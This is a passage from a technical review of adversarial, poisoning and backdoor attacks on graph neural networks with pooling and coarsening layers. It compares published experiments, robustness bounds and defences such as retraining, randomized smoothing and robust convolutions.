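Coarsening lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the clean graph and 19.2 on the poisoned one, while the backdoor's success rate also fell. With 30% of the nodes kept, the drops in accuracy were 1.9 and 34.2 points. These results include the clean coarsened baseline that the poisoning study lacks, so they are better evidence of amplification than most of the results in that study's table. Zhu and colleagues suggest that coarsening mixes the features of injected and original nodes. The backdoor's success rate may have fallen partly because the model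 performed poorly overall, but on Pubmed the rate fell by 26 points while accuracy hardly changed.

The attack budget in this test was very large, with nine new nodes for every ten original nodes, which nearly doubled the size of the graph. The effect also depends on the data. On Cora, with six-node triggers on 15% of the nodes, reducing the graph to 30% of its nodes lowered accuracy by 34 points, compared with 3.6 on the clean graph. On Pubmed, even nine-node triggers at that rate produced no extra loss. Yet coarsening amplified Mettack most on Pubmed, so a graph's vulnerability may depend on the attack.

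### Follow-up work

None of the later papers directly replicates the two studies, but several cover similar cases. Wu, Li and colleagues added random edges to Cora before coarsening it with their own method, which merges a node into a neighbour that is linked to all of the node's other neighbours. After they added 10% more edges, accuracy was 80.1% with 50% of the nodes remaining, 79.7% with 30% and 82.0% with 10%. Heavier coarsening therefore did not make random additions more harmful. However, an attacker would choose edges far more carefully, and the method favours merges between nodes with the same label, which may protect it.

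Graph condensation learns a small artificial graph designed to train a model as well as the original does, instead of merging nodes into supernodes. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation*, found that attacks on the original graph considerably reduced the quality of the condensed one, so damage can survive a reduction without supernodes. Condensing clean Cora lowered three measures of how hard the classes are to separate, by 89% on average, but when the graph was attacked first, the measures rose by an average of 548% in the condensed version. MedianGCN, a network designed to resist bad edges, did worse than the standard method, whether the researchers used it during condensation or afterwards.

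Reduction does not always break triggers. In *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024), the attacker runs the condensation and inserts triggers during it, and the resulting backdoors had high success rates. The attackers in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had lower success rates, but they did not control the reduction or design their triggers for it. An attacker who does may succeed more often.

*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) adds to the evidence for edge removal. A network trained on a pruned version of Citeseer kept an accuracy near 66.3% at every attack budget tested. However, the experimenters designed the harmful edges on the original graph and then added the same edges to the pruned one, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the pruning.

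### From preprocessing to pooling layers

The finding most likely to carry over to pooling is that an attacker's edges can change which nodes a grouping rule puts together. Coarsening absorbed more than 80% of Mettack's edges on Pubmed, and a pooling layer that finds its groups with a fixed structural rule, as HIBPool does, can be influenced in the same way. DiffPool's learned assignments also depend on the edges, but these experiments don't show how often an edit would change them. Poisoned training graphs could damage a pooling network's weights through badly mixed supernodes, by the same argument as for Mettack.

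The label mismatch does not carry over to pooling networks, which train on whole-graph labels, so their supernodes have no labels for a bad merge to corrupt. The accuracy losses on Pubmed therefore do not show how large the effect would be in graph classification. The closest experiment to that task used clean data. Wu, Li and colleagues coarsened the molecule graphs in MUTAG, a small benchmark, to half their size, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to between 76.5% and 86.1%, depending on the coarsening method.

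The reassuring result on evasion attacks does not apply to pooling networks either. The models in both studies made their predictions on full graphs, but a pooling network merges nodes during every prediction, so an edit to the input can change which nodes it merges.

Coarsening may not protect even against backdoors. In the four-node example, it interferes with the trigger because the model trains on 0.75 but receives 0.5 at test time. A pooling layer that merges the trigger in training would probably merge it at test time too, so the model would receive 0.75 both times.

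## How does attacking a pooling layer differ from attacking plain message passing?

In a flat model, the effect of an edit spreads by one hop per layer. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, use this to speed up Nettack, an early attack on node classification. In a network with two graph convolutions, a node's prediction depends only on nodes up to two hops away, so the attack can skip most of the graph. In graph classification, the readout combines all the node vectors, so an edit anywhere can affect the output, but only through the vectors of nodes near the edit, because all other vectors stay the same.

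### The bounds for flat readouts

Ennadir and colleagues bound how far a feature attack can move the vector of the whole graph in a flat model with L graph convolutions. Their bound γ depends on the readout:

- Sum: γ = ε K Σᵤ ŵᵤ
- Mean: γ = ε K (1/n) Σᵤ ŵᵤ
- Maximum: γ = ε K √min(n, d) maxᵤ ŵᵤ

The budget ε limits the size of the change in the feature matrix. K is the product of the norms of the L weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The walk count ŵᵤ covers all walks of L − 1 steps from node u, each weighted by the entries of Â along it. It is high when changes elsewhere can reach u by many routes. The third bound has a square root because the maximum can take each of the d entries of the graph's vector from a different node. The proof also assumes an activation function that never enlarges differences, such as the rectifier.

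In the four-node chain from the first section, with two layers and all weights equal to 1, the walk counts are 0.91 for the end nodes and 1.07 for the middle ones. The bounds are then 3.97ε for the sum, 0.99ε for the mean and 1.07ε for the maximum. A direct calculation shows that no feature edit of length ε can move the sum by more than 1.99ε, so the bound for the sum is twice as large as it needs to be. This is because the proof bounds each node's change as if the whole budget acted on that node, then adds up the results.

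The theorem covers only the average damage within the budget, but its proof bounds the shift in the graph's vector for every permitted feature change and averages only in the last step, so the same γ also limits the worst-case shift. Whether that shift changes the label depends on how close the vector was to another class. On PROTEINS and D&D, Ennadir and colleagues measured the largest shifts with the sum and the smallest with the mean, as the bounds suggest, but accuracy did not follow the same order. Under a gradient attack on edges, the sum readout was more accurate than the mean on PROTEINS (45.8% against 34.2%) and less accurate on D&D (6.7% against 12.6%).

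Ennadir and colleagues also give bounds for graph isomorphism networks, which add neighbours' vectors without normalising them. For the sum readout, γ = K(2BL|E| + nε), where B limits the size of the features and |E| is the number of edges. The first term remains even when ε is zero, so this bound does not guarantee that small edits do little damage.

### Why one such bound cannot cover selection pooling

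While the kept set stays the same, a network with selection pooling also responds smoothly to feature changes. Two earlier results show how long that lasts for TopKPool. By the proof above, no node's vector moves by more than εKŵᵤ. TopKPool keeps the same nodes as long as every vector moves by less than half the selection margin Δ. The kept set is therefore safe while

ε < Δ / (2K maxᵤ ŵᵤ)

With K = 2, a largest walk count of 1.07 and a margin of 0.05, this guarantee covers budgets up to about 0.012. At an exact tie, the margin is zero and the guarantee covers nothing. Each further pooling layer has its own margin, so the guarantee holds for the kept nodes across all layers only if the budget is below every layer's limit.

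Above the limit, two nodes may swap and the output may jump. A bound that covers swaps therefore needs a fixed term that does not shrink with the budget, like the first term in the bound for graph isomorphism networks.

Edge edits are never infinitely small, but we can compare how the two models respond by gradually increasing the weight of a new edge from 0 to 1. For edge 3–6 in the six-node example, the flat model's total rises linearly from 12.0 to 13.5. The pooled total falls slightly from 7.425 to 7.40 as the weight rises to 0.56, then drops to 4.27 when node 6 replaces node 3.

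A maximum readout also compares all the nodes, and the node that supplies an entry of the output can change. The output doesn't jump when this happens, because the two nodes have equal values for that entry at that point. The output of selection pooling can jump, because the layer compares one number per node but passes on the whole vector. Suppose two nodes have the vectors (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 9), the score is the first entry, and the layer keeps one node. A tiny change to either first entry can switch the second entry of the output between 1 and 9. A maximum readout gives 9 for the second entry in both cases.

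### Distance gives less protection

In *Edge Contraction Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, Diehl (2019) objects that TopKPool's choice of nodes depends on the state of the whole graph, and thinks the same objection applies to SAGPool.

The difference is clearest in a graph with two disconnected parts. With plain message passing, an edit in one part cannot change any node vector in the other. With selection pooling, raising a node's score in the first part can make the pooling layer drop a node from the second, along with the edges that later layers would have used there.

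Diehl's alternative, EdgePool, is a cluster pooling method that merges pairs of linked nodes. It scores each edge from the vectors of its two endpoints and normalises the scores among the edges that meet at a node. It then merges pairs in descending order of edge score, skipping any edge that touches a node it has already merged. Diehl argues that the decision on an edge can change only if the scores around it change.

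That is true of the edge's score but not always of the decision to merge. Suppose the edge scores fall steadily along a stretch of a long chain. EdgePool merges nodes 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6. If an edit raises the score of edge 2–3 above that of edge 1–2, the layer instead merges 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 6 with 7. Every pair changes, even though the scores further along stay the same. This constructed example doesn't show how often such cascades happen.

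Merging also shortens paths for the layers that follow. In a chain of eight nodes, three convolutions carry a change at node 1 as far as node 4. If the network merges neighbouring pairs after the first convolution and again after the second, the third convolution carries the change to the supernode that contains nodes 5 to 8. DiffPool shortens paths further because its soft assignments give every node a positive share in every supernode. Any graph with at least one edge therefore produces links between all pairs of supernodes, though some may be very weak, and one convolution after the merge can spread an error to every supernode. A flat model's readout also combines these nodes, but in a hierarchical network the error can reach distant vectors early enough to affect later groupings.

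Plain selection pooling keeps only existing edges, so it can lengthen or break the path between two kept nodes but never shorten it. Gao and Ji add links to repair poor connectivity, but these links also give errors a shorter route, because one step in the pooled graph can then cover two steps in the original.

In one respect, selection pooling confines errors better than a flat model does, because an edit among nodes that the layer drops may disappear with them. In the pooling benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a picture of one molecule from MUTAG shows TopKPool and SAGPool keeping nodes from a single dense region, while GSAPool keeps nodes from several functional groups. An edit to a side group would not affect the first two methods if it was too far from the kept region for the convolutions to carry it there and moved no node's score past the cutoff. But the network would also be unable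 to use any information about the label in that side group.

### What the gradient leaves out

The gate passes the gradient of the classification loss only to the pooling scores of kept nodes. The gradient does not account for changes in which nodes are kept. If a dropped node is too far from the kept nodes for a convolution to connect them, the gradient for its features is exactly zero, even if its score is just below the cutoff.

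In the six-node example, the gradient predicts that adding edge 3–6 would lower the pooled total by 0.06, but adding it actually lowers the total by 3.1. The gradient ranks edges 1–4 and 2–4 first, predicting a fall of 0.9 for each. An attacker who followed this ranking would reduce the total by 9% instead of 42%. For the flat model, the gradient predicts that adding edge 3–6 would raise the total by 1.5, which is exact because the total happens to be linear in the edge's weight.

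This is a good reason to attack the scores directly, since they change smoothly on both sides of the cutoff. But an attacker can also use the loss gradient to find damaging edits through the kept nodes, as the fast gradient attack did on SAGPool. A swap in the ranking also may not change the label. An attacker with access to the model could use the scores to list possible swaps, then run the whole network on each to see which ones change the label.

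### How attacks on message passing choose their targets

Nettack tries to change the label of one chosen node. The attacker edits the target node itself in a direct attack, or only other nodes in an influencer attack, which relies on message passing to carry the effect to the target. The surrogate model is two graph convolutions with no nonlinearity between them, so its class scores are Â²XW. At each step, Nettack picks the edit that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the right one.

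Zügner and colleagues avoid gradients for edges because an edge is either present or absent. They derive a formula for the entries of Â² after one edge changes that accounts for the new neighbour counts. The attack can therefore compute the surrogate's exact output for each candidate edge without recomputing it from the whole graph.

The pooling scores in Tang and colleagues' surrogate have the same form, Â²Xw, with a single column w in place of W. An attacker could therefore use Nettack's formula to compute the exact scores after every possible edge edit. This would avoid the errors in Tang and colleagues' gradient formula, which leaves out changes in neighbour counts. The attacker could then target swaps directly by choosing the edge that most reduces the selection margin.

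A flat classifier also has a threshold, where one class's score overtakes another's and the label flips. Nettack's loss measures the distance to it. In a pooling network, the node ranking adds another threshold before the later layers, and crossing this one may not change the label.

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who can see the graph but not the model's weights or predictions. The attacker must choose which nodes' features to change, but can change only a few and cannot choose the best-connected ones, such as celebrity accounts in a social network.

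Their answer uses a random walk that, at each step, either stays where it is or moves to a neighbour, with equal probability for each option. Let M be the matrix of these probabilities. Under simplifying assumptions about the labels and the network, the expected first-order change in the loss from editing node i is

δᵢ = C Σⱼ (Mᴸ)ⱼᵢ

where C is the same for every node. The sum adds up, over all starting nodes j, the probability that a walk of L steps ends at i. The attacker can calculate it from the graph alone.

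Picking the nodes with the largest sums raised the loss almost in proportion to the size of the feature change, but accuracy on Citeseer soon stopped falling. Ma and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns, because nearby edits tend to cause the same nodes to be misclassified. Their improved version excludes the neighbours of each node it picks and stops counting nodes that are probably misclassified because of earlier picks. Tang and colleagues' loss has a similar inefficiency, since it rewards lowering a node's score further after the node has fallen below the cutoff.

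On Cora, the improved version edited 1% of the nodes, chosen from outside the best-connected 10%, and lowered a two-layer graph convolutional network's accuracy from 85.6% to 78.5%. The accuracy of a seven-layer network that combines the outputs of all its layers fell from 86.2% to 52.7%. Edits affect more distant nodes in a deeper network, which may explain the larger drop, but the two architectures also differ in other ways.

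Ma and colleagues' sums and the walk counts in Ennadir and colleagues' bounds both describe influence in a flat model mainly through the graph's structure. With selection pooling, influence also depends on which nodes the layer keeps. In the six-node graph, with one averaging layer and a sum readout, node 5 has the second-highest influence at 1.17, behind node 3 at 1.25. With the pooling layer added, a small change to node 5's feature has no effect, because it enters only the scores of nodes 4, 5 and 6, which the layer drops. To predict which nodes will be dropped, an attacker needs the features and, in a trained network, some idea of the weights. When cluster pooling follows a fixed structural rule, an attacker can compute the groups from the graph alone.

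### What traces the edits leave

Nettack restricts its edits to make them inconspicuous. It allows an edge edit only if a statistical test finds almost no change in the degree distribution (how many nodes have one neighbour, two neighbours and so on). It adds a feature to a node only if that feature already occurs often enough alongside the node's existing ones. In a citation network, for example, it can't give a document two words that never appear together elsewhere. The degree test assumes the long-tailed distribution typical of large networks, so it would be a poor fit for a molecule of 30 atoms.

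Tang and colleagues compared their graphs before and after the attack. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the degree distributions (zero for identical distributions) was at most 0.077 on each of the six data sets. They also measured how clearly each graph divides into communities and how unevenly its nodes can reach the rest of the graph. Both measures differed significantly on every data set (p ≤ 0.004).

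They take this as evidence that the attack disturbs the graph's hierarchical structure. However, a p-value does not measure the size of a change, and without running the same test on random edits, we cannot tell whether this trace is specific to an attack on pooling. A defender who receives only the edited graph also has no original to compare it with.

In the table below, the entries on pooling are derived in the text unless they name an experiment.

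| | Flat model | Selection pooling | Cluster pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is attacked | Node vectors, directly or through their neighbours | The ranking of the nodes and the strength of their gates | The groups and the vectors merged within them |
| Where the error travels | One hop per layer, then into the readout | Also to nodes near the cutoff, however far away they are | Into the whole supernode, then along shortened paths |
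| What limits it | Budget, weight norms and walk counts, as Ennadir and colleagues proved for feature edits | The selection margin; edits among dropped nodes may vanish | Averaging with clean values, unless the whole group shares the error |
| What trace it leaves | The edited edge remains in the graph that every layer uses | The edge may be missing from the pooled graph; Tang and colleagues measured small shifts in degrees and significant ones in community structure | The edge becomes part of a link or loop; in experiments on coarsened citation graphs, supernodes absorbed many of the attacker's edges |

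## Are networks with hierarchical pooling measurably easier to fool than flat ones?

Published comparisons do not show a consistent difference. In the closest one, Ennadir and colleagues attacked flat readouts and selection pooling in otherwise identical networks, and the most robust method varied by data set. They did not test cluster pooling, and they probably pooled only once, so their results are weak evidence about networks that shrink a graph in stages.

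### One network, several kinds of pooling

Ennadir and colleagues used a network with two graph convolutions, a pooling step and a small classifier. They changed only the pooling and ran each experiment ten times. Their attack greedily edits the edges with the largest gradients. It can change up to 30% of a graph's edges, which is about ten in an average NCI1 compound and 215 in an average D&D protein.

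The table shows the percentage of graphs classified correctly before and after this attack, with the standard deviation of the accuracy after the attack. The standard deviations of the accuracies before the attack range from 0.4 to 6.7 points.

| Data set | Sum | Mean | Maximum | SAGPool | TopKPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 74.2 → 45.8 ± 2.9 | 70.8 → 34.2 ± 2.1 | 73.2 → 28.2 ± 3.5 | 72.3 → 45.5 ± 2.1 | 73.2 → 48.5 ± 1.2 |
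| D&D | 75.1 → 6.7 ± 2.0 | 70.1 → 12.6 ± 3.6 | 74.1 → 8.7 ± 5.2 | 71.3 → 9.0 ± 3.8 | 74.4 → 5.9 ± 2.9 |
| NCI1 | 70.6 → 23.4 ± 1.1 | 67.9 → 14.1 ± 2.1 | 68.2 → 19.7 ± 1.7 | 70.4 → 22.3 ± 1.3 | 70.9 → 23.2 ± 2.7 |
| ENZYMES | 33.4 → 2.7 ± 2.1 | 27.7 → 3.3 ± 1.3 | 27.7 → 9.8 ± 2.3 | 26.1 → 8.9 ± 2.1 | 27.7 → 6.7 ± 1.4 |
| IMDB-B | 52.9 → 52.0 ± 2.8 | 62.7 → 61.3 ± 4.4 | 56.7 → 32.0 ± 5.8 | 63.7 → 61.3 ± 3.2 | 52.0 → 47.0 ± 4.5 |
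| REDDIT-B | 77.5 → 69.0 ± 1.4 | 70.0 → 57.5 ± 2.5 | 72.0 → 62.0 ± 2.5 | 70.5 → 55.5 ± 1.9 | 78.5 → 55.5 ± 1.9 |
| ER_MD | 64.0 → 40.4 ± 3.2 | 61.1 → 44.5 ± 3.8 | 61.4 → 45.8 ± 3.3 | 61.1 → 45.9 ± 2.8 | 66.3 → 37.4 ± 5.3 |
| MSRC_9 | 88.6 → 82.6 ± 2.8 | 88.6 → 84.1 ± 2.1 | 88.6 → 78.0 ± 2.9 | 90.1 → 82.6 ± 2.3 | 87.1 → 54.6 ± 1.9 |

A flat readout kept the highest accuracy on five data sets, a selection method did so on two, and IMDB-B was a tie. Several of these leads are smaller than the variation between runs. On ER_MD, for example, SAGPool leads the maximum readout by 0.1 points.

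SAGPool had the highest average accuracy after the attack across the eight data sets (41%), TopKPool had the lowest (35%), and the three flat readouts fell in between. The gap between these two selection methods is therefore larger than the gap between SAGPool and the best flat readout. SAGPool's ranking may be steadier because it directly uses a node's neighbours to score it, but the experiment did not record which nodes each method kept, so this explanation is untested.

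TopKPool's low average comes mostly from MSRC_9, a set of graphs made from images. Without MSRC_9, it would average 32.0%, close to the mean readout's 32.5%. MSRC_9 has only 221 graphs, so a tenth of it is 22 graphs, and TopKPool's fall from 87.1% to 54.6% amounts to about seven of them.

The REDDIT-B figures also call for caution. TopKPool has the same average accuracy, 55.5%, under the gradient attack and a second, genetic attack. PANPool and SortPool, which are not in the table, also each have the same average under both attacks, so one row may contain copied values. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, every network classified at most a third of the clean graphs correctly, so these models are too weak to be a good basis for comparing robustness.

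#### Other attacks and other convolutions

The gradient attack may understate the weakness of selection pooling, because the gradient does not show which edits would swap a kept node for a dropped one. The genetic attack avoids this problem by trying edits on the model and combining the most harmful ones. Ennadir and colleagues took both attacks from Dai, Li and colleagues' *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018).

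On NCI1, SAGPool's accuracy was 22.3% under the gradient attack and 18.7% under the genetic one. The maximum readout had a larger gap, 19.7% against 9.3%. Its gradient reaches only the nodes that currently supply the largest values, so gradient attacks can miss weaknesses in flat models too. Under the most damaging of the gradient, genetic and random attacks for each method on each data set, average accuracy was 40.3% for both SAGPool and the sum readout, 38.9% for the mean readout, 34.9% for TopKPool and 33.3% for the maximum readout.

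Under gradient attacks on node features, the five methods differed clearly only on the D&D data set. SAGPool kept 49.9% accuracy and TopKPool 28.7%, while the flat readouts kept between 36.9% and 46.4%. On each of the other four data sets tested, the five methods were within about 4 points of one another.

Ennadir and colleagues also repeated the edge attack on six data sets with graph isomorphism layers instead of ordinary graph convolutions. On PROTEINS, the maximum readout went from the lowest accuracy of the five methods to the highest, at 41.3%, while TopKPool, previously the highest, fell to 26.5%. On MSRC_9, TopKPool kept 69.6% accuracy, second only to the mean readout. Its sharp drop in the earlier test therefore depended on the convolutions as well as on its ranking rule. Across the six data sets, each method's average accuracy under attack was between 30% and 34%.

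Using convolutions designed to resist attacks also changes how the pooling methods rank. On D&D, the mean readout beat TopKPool by 51.2% to 10.9% with SoftMedian, which gives less weight to unusual neighbours, but TopKPool won by 44.5% to 22.8% with R-GCN, another robust design. A pooling method's robustness evidently depends on the network it is used in.

### What a single pooling step leaves out

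Ennadir and colleagues define pooling as a step that follows the last convolution, and they mention no stacked pooling layers when describing their experiments. If they used SAGPool and TopKPool this way, no convolution ran on the smaller graph, so the experiment tested the ranking of nodes but not how a wrong ranking affects later layers. In the six-node example, edge 3–6 lowered the pooled total by 42% after a second layer, but it would have changed a sum taken immediately after selection by only 1%.

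Attacks have been tested on networks with stacked pooling layers, but not in a controlled comparison with flat networks. CAMA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, badly degraded the performance of a Graph U-Net with four gPool layers. That network differs from a flat one in more than its pooling, so a gap in accuracy between the two would not show that pooling was responsible.

Other general attacks need no special version for pooling networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) introduces GRABNEL, a black-box attack that uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a simple model to the results of earlier trials and uses that model to choose the next trial. The experiments covered several mainstream networks and changed only edges, although the method could also handle features. Because GRABNEL observes outputs, a jump in a pooling layer would not hide a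 harmful edit once the attack had tried it, though it might make the next result harder to predict.

An attacker may see only the predicted label, with no class probabilities, as Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2023) assume in *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network*. They adapted an existing edge attack to inject nodes and tested it on NCI1 and two other data sets. Such an attacker could change which nodes a selection pooling layer keeps without knowing the scores, though this follows from the pooling rule, not from their experiment.

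### Random noise in stacked pooling networks

The pooling benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses a hierarchical network with three graph convolutions, two pooling layers and a mean readout. The full benchmark covers 17 methods and 28 data sets, but its noise tests for graph classification cover only eight methods and four data sets (PROTEINS, NCI1, NCI109 and MUTAG). These tests add edges, remove edges or mask node features at random, each with a probability of 50%. Wang and colleagues call these changes attacks, but they did not search for the most harmful edits.

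The next table gives each method's accuracy averaged over the four data sets, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Clean | Edges added | Edges removed | Features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopKPool | 73.4 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| SAGPool | 75.2 | 72.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| ASAP | 72.5 | 72.9 | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| PANPool | 73.2 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| KMISPool | 74.4 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 72.1 |
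| DiffPool | 76.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| MinCutPool | 76.8 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| JustBalancePool | 75.8 | 72.3 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that cluster pooling (the last three rows) is more robust than node dropping. Its average accuracy under noise is higher, at 71.0% against 69.1% for node dropping. But that gap comes almost entirely from PANPool, whose accuracy on PROTEINS fell below 40% with a standard deviation of about 42 points when edges were noisy. Some of those runs must have failed outright. Without PANPool, the node-dropping methods average 70.7%. If ASAP is also counted as cluster pooling, because it merges neighbourhoods, node dropping leads by 71.2% to 70.5%.

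Cluster pooling also had higher clean accuracy. It lost 5.3 points on average under noise, while the node-dropping methods other than PANPool lost 3.2, so these results do not show that merging nodes makes a network less sensitive to noise.

KMISPool was the most robust when the graph's edges changed. It picks central nodes that are more than a set number of steps apart, which spreads them across the graph. On NCI1 with edges removed, it scored 73.6%, compared with 66.2% for the next best method. On MUTAG, however, TopKPool had the highest accuracy under both kinds of edge noise. MUTAG has only 188 graphs, so a single graph in a 15% test set changes accuracy by about 3.5 points.

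Two oddities in the tables weaken all these comparisons. First, in 18 of the 96 noisy results, the method was more accurate than on clean graphs. One possible reason is that the noise was also in the training graphs and helped the network generalise, but the paper does not specify whether it altered training graphs, test graphs or both. Second, DiffPool, MinCutPool and JustBalancePool each have exactly the same mean and standard deviation on NCI1 as on NCI109 when edges are removed, probably because one set of values was copied from the other.

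The benchmark has no flat model for graph classification, so it cannot show whether pooling helps or harms robustness. For node classification, it includes networks without pooling, which matched most pooling methods on clean data, but it does not test those networks under noise.

### How much harm can a wrong grouping do?

An attack on cluster pooling matters only if later layers depend on the groups. Mesquita, Souza and Kaski (2020), in *Rethinking Pooling in Graph Neural Networks*, found that random groupings do about as well as learned ones. This suggests that a network can tolerate meaningless groups, so an attacker might gain little by changing them.

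However, training with random groups is different from changing the groups after training. Suppose a graph of class A has four nodes with features 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a graph of class B has four nodes with features of 0.5. A pooling layer merges the nodes into two pairs and averages each pair. If it has learned to pair similar nodes, class A gives supernodes with values 1 and 0, and class B gives 0.5 and 0.5. The next layer can distinguish the classes by the largest value. An attacker who makes the layer pair each 1 with a 0 turns class A's values into 0.5 and 0.5, the same as class B's.

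A network trained with random pairs cannot rely on that rule, because two of the three possible pairings give class A the values 0.5 and 0.5. But if an earlier layer also computes the square of each feature, a network can use the average square, which is 0.5 for class A and 0.25 for class B whichever nodes are paired. This network is as accurate as the first one, and changing its groups doesn't reduce its accuracy. Equal accuracy on clean graphs is therefore weak evidence of how much either network depends on its groups.

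KMISPool's results are weak evidence that a trained network can tolerate changes in which nodes the pooling method selects. Removing half the edges must change the distances between many nodes, and so probably the selection, yet average accuracy did not fall. But if the training graphs were also noisy, the network may have learned to cope with such changes.

In *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, Duval and Malliaros (2022) treat the success of random pooling as a reason to design better groups. They argue that existing methods ignore patterns involving more than two nodes, so their method, HoscPool, takes motifs (small recurring patterns such as triangles) into account when it forms groups. They report that HoscPool performed best in their experiments.

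In the benchmark, HoscPool came second of 17 methods on NCI1, at 76.9%, but grouping by triangles cannot explain that result because the data set's compounds contain almost no triangles. On D&D, HoscPool, MinCutPool and JustBalancePool all scored 71.77%, with the same standard deviation. This could be another copying error, or the three networks may have made the same predictions despite their different grouping objectives. Either way, the D&D scores are not evidence that better groups helped.

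Duval and Malliaros's accuracy experiments do not measure what happens when an attacker changes the groups of a trained network. One could test this by replacing the learned groups with random ones at prediction time, without changing the graph or the weights. A large drop in accuracy would show that the network depends on its groups, but a small drop would be only partly reassuring, since an attacker might find a grouping worse than a random one.

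### A test that would isolate the pooling layer

An edit can do harm through the convolutions, through the pooling layer's choices, or through both. An experimenter could separate these effects by running both the clean and the attacked graph with each set of kept nodes. For edge 3–6 in the six-node example, the pooled totals would be:

| | Nodes kept on the clean graph (1, 2, 3) | Nodes kept on the attacked graph (1, 2, 6) |
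|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 7.425 | 4.2 (−43%) |
| Attacked graph | 7.38 (−0.6%) | 4.3 (−42%) |

The attack does almost no damage if the network keeps its original nodes, but keeping the wrong ones lowers the total by more than 40% even on the clean graph. The pooling layer's choice of nodes is clearly the cause in this example. In a real network, the experimenter would compare accuracy instead of totals and fix the choices at every pooling layer. For cluster pooling, the experimenter would fix the assignment matrices instead of the kept nodes. Injected nodes need an additional rule because they are not in the clean graph's selection or groups.

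Testing an attack on one network would show how it works there, but not whether a flat network would have been safer. That comparison requires training three versions with the same convolutions: one without pooling, one with learned pooling between the convolutions, and one with random pooling choices that the attacker's edits cannot influence. If the learned version loses more accuracy under attack than the random one, the attacker's influence over the pooling choices is probably the cause. If both lose more than the flat version, shrinking the graph may itself be responsible.

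The attacker should design separate edits for each version and check them by running the whole network. The comparison should count only graphs that all three versions classify correctly before the attack. Otherwise a network with near-chance accuracy before the attack, like the one with the sum readout on IMDB-B, could look robust because it had little accuracy to lose.

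## Which defences protect the pooling stage?

Nobody appears to have shown that a network with several pooling layers keeps choosing the right nodes or groups when the attacker knows its defence. Certificates come closest, and some hold for any network, including one with pooling layers. But they work by classifying noisy or fragmentary versions of the graph, which leave the pooling layers little structure to use. The other defences change the training, the grouping, the final readout or the input edges, and most of their tests used random noise or general-purpose attacks.

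### Retraining on attacked graphs

Tang and colleagues tried the simplest defence on D&D and Mutagenicity. They used their surrogate to attack the training graphs, then retrained SAGPool and HGP-SL on the original and attacked graphs. The retrained networks classified attacked test graphs much more accurately than the original networks did. They report only a small loss of accuracy on a test set containing both clean and attacked graphs, and give no separate result for the clean graphs.

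This is an easy test because the same generator produced the attacks for both training and testing. It chooses every edit to lower a score of the form Â²Xw, so the networks may have learned to resist that one pattern without ranking nodes more reliably. An attacker who knew about the retraining could train a new surrogate on the mixed data and design new edits, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

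Ennadir and colleagues ran their gradient attack on SAGPool and TopKPool, combining each with four defences: retraining, randomized smoothing, SoftMedian and R-GCN. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes a majority vote. SoftMedian and R-GCN are the robust convolutions mentioned earlier. The table shows the percentage of attacked graphs classified correctly.

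| Data set and pooling | No defence | Retraining | Smoothing | SoftMedian | R-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, SAGPool | 45.5 | 49.1 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 59.2 |
| PROTEINS, TopKPool | 48.5 | 46.1 | 56.1 | 52.4 | 63.1 |
| D&D, SAGPool | 9.0 | 19.6 | 34.1 | 46.1 | 38.7 |
| D&D, TopKPool | 5.9 | 8.7 | 45.1 | 10.9 | 44.5 |
| ER_MD, SAGPool | 45.9 | 48.6 | 48.3 | 43.4 | 49.3 |
| ER_MD, TopKPool | 37.4 | 42.3 | 40.1 | 42.3 | 28.0 |

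On average, retraining raised accuracy by about 4 points, and smoothing and R-GCN each raised it by about 15. Smoothing did little harm on clean graphs, where accuracy changed by between −3.4 and +0.9 points. R-GCN acts on the convolutions that feed the ranking, so it may have made the scores steadier, but the experiment did not record which nodes the networks kept.

The result for smoothing may be too favourable. A vote count has no useful gradient, so the attack probably followed the gradient of the network behind the vote. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could average the gradients over many altered copies of the graph.

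### Fixed communities and an information penalty

HIBPool, the cluster pooling method of Roy and colleagues, finds its groups with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for the grouping with the highest modularity:

Q = Σ over groups c of [e_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, e_c is the number inside group c, and d_c is the sum of the neighbour counts of the group's nodes. The squared term is roughly the share of edges expected inside the group by chance, so Q is high when groups have more internal edges than expected.

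Training then minimises

−I(Y; S) + β I(A, X; S)

where Y is the label, S is the vector for the whole graph, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises whatever S retains from the edges and features. Roy and colleagues set β to 0.01. Because they cannot compute either term directly, they use the ordinary classification loss for the first and a sampled estimate of an upper bound for the second.

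A vector that retains little besides the label should contain less irrelevant noise. But the penalty does not push the network to discard a feature that predicts the label well on clean graphs, and an attacker would change that feature.

#### The noise test

Roy and colleagues tested pooling networks by adding Gaussian noise to every node feature. They scaled the noise relative to r, the largest feature value of each node, averaged over all nodes. The table compares accuracy without noise to accuracy at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 2r.

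| Data set | DiffPool | ASAP | HIBPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 62.32 → 35.09 | 71.48 → 48.17 | 83.45 → 79.35 |
| D&D | 66.95 → 45.83 | 76.87 → 61.28 | 83.05 → 80.50 |
| PROTEINS | 68.20 → 36.44 | 74.19 → 44.25 | 82.88 → 81.08 |

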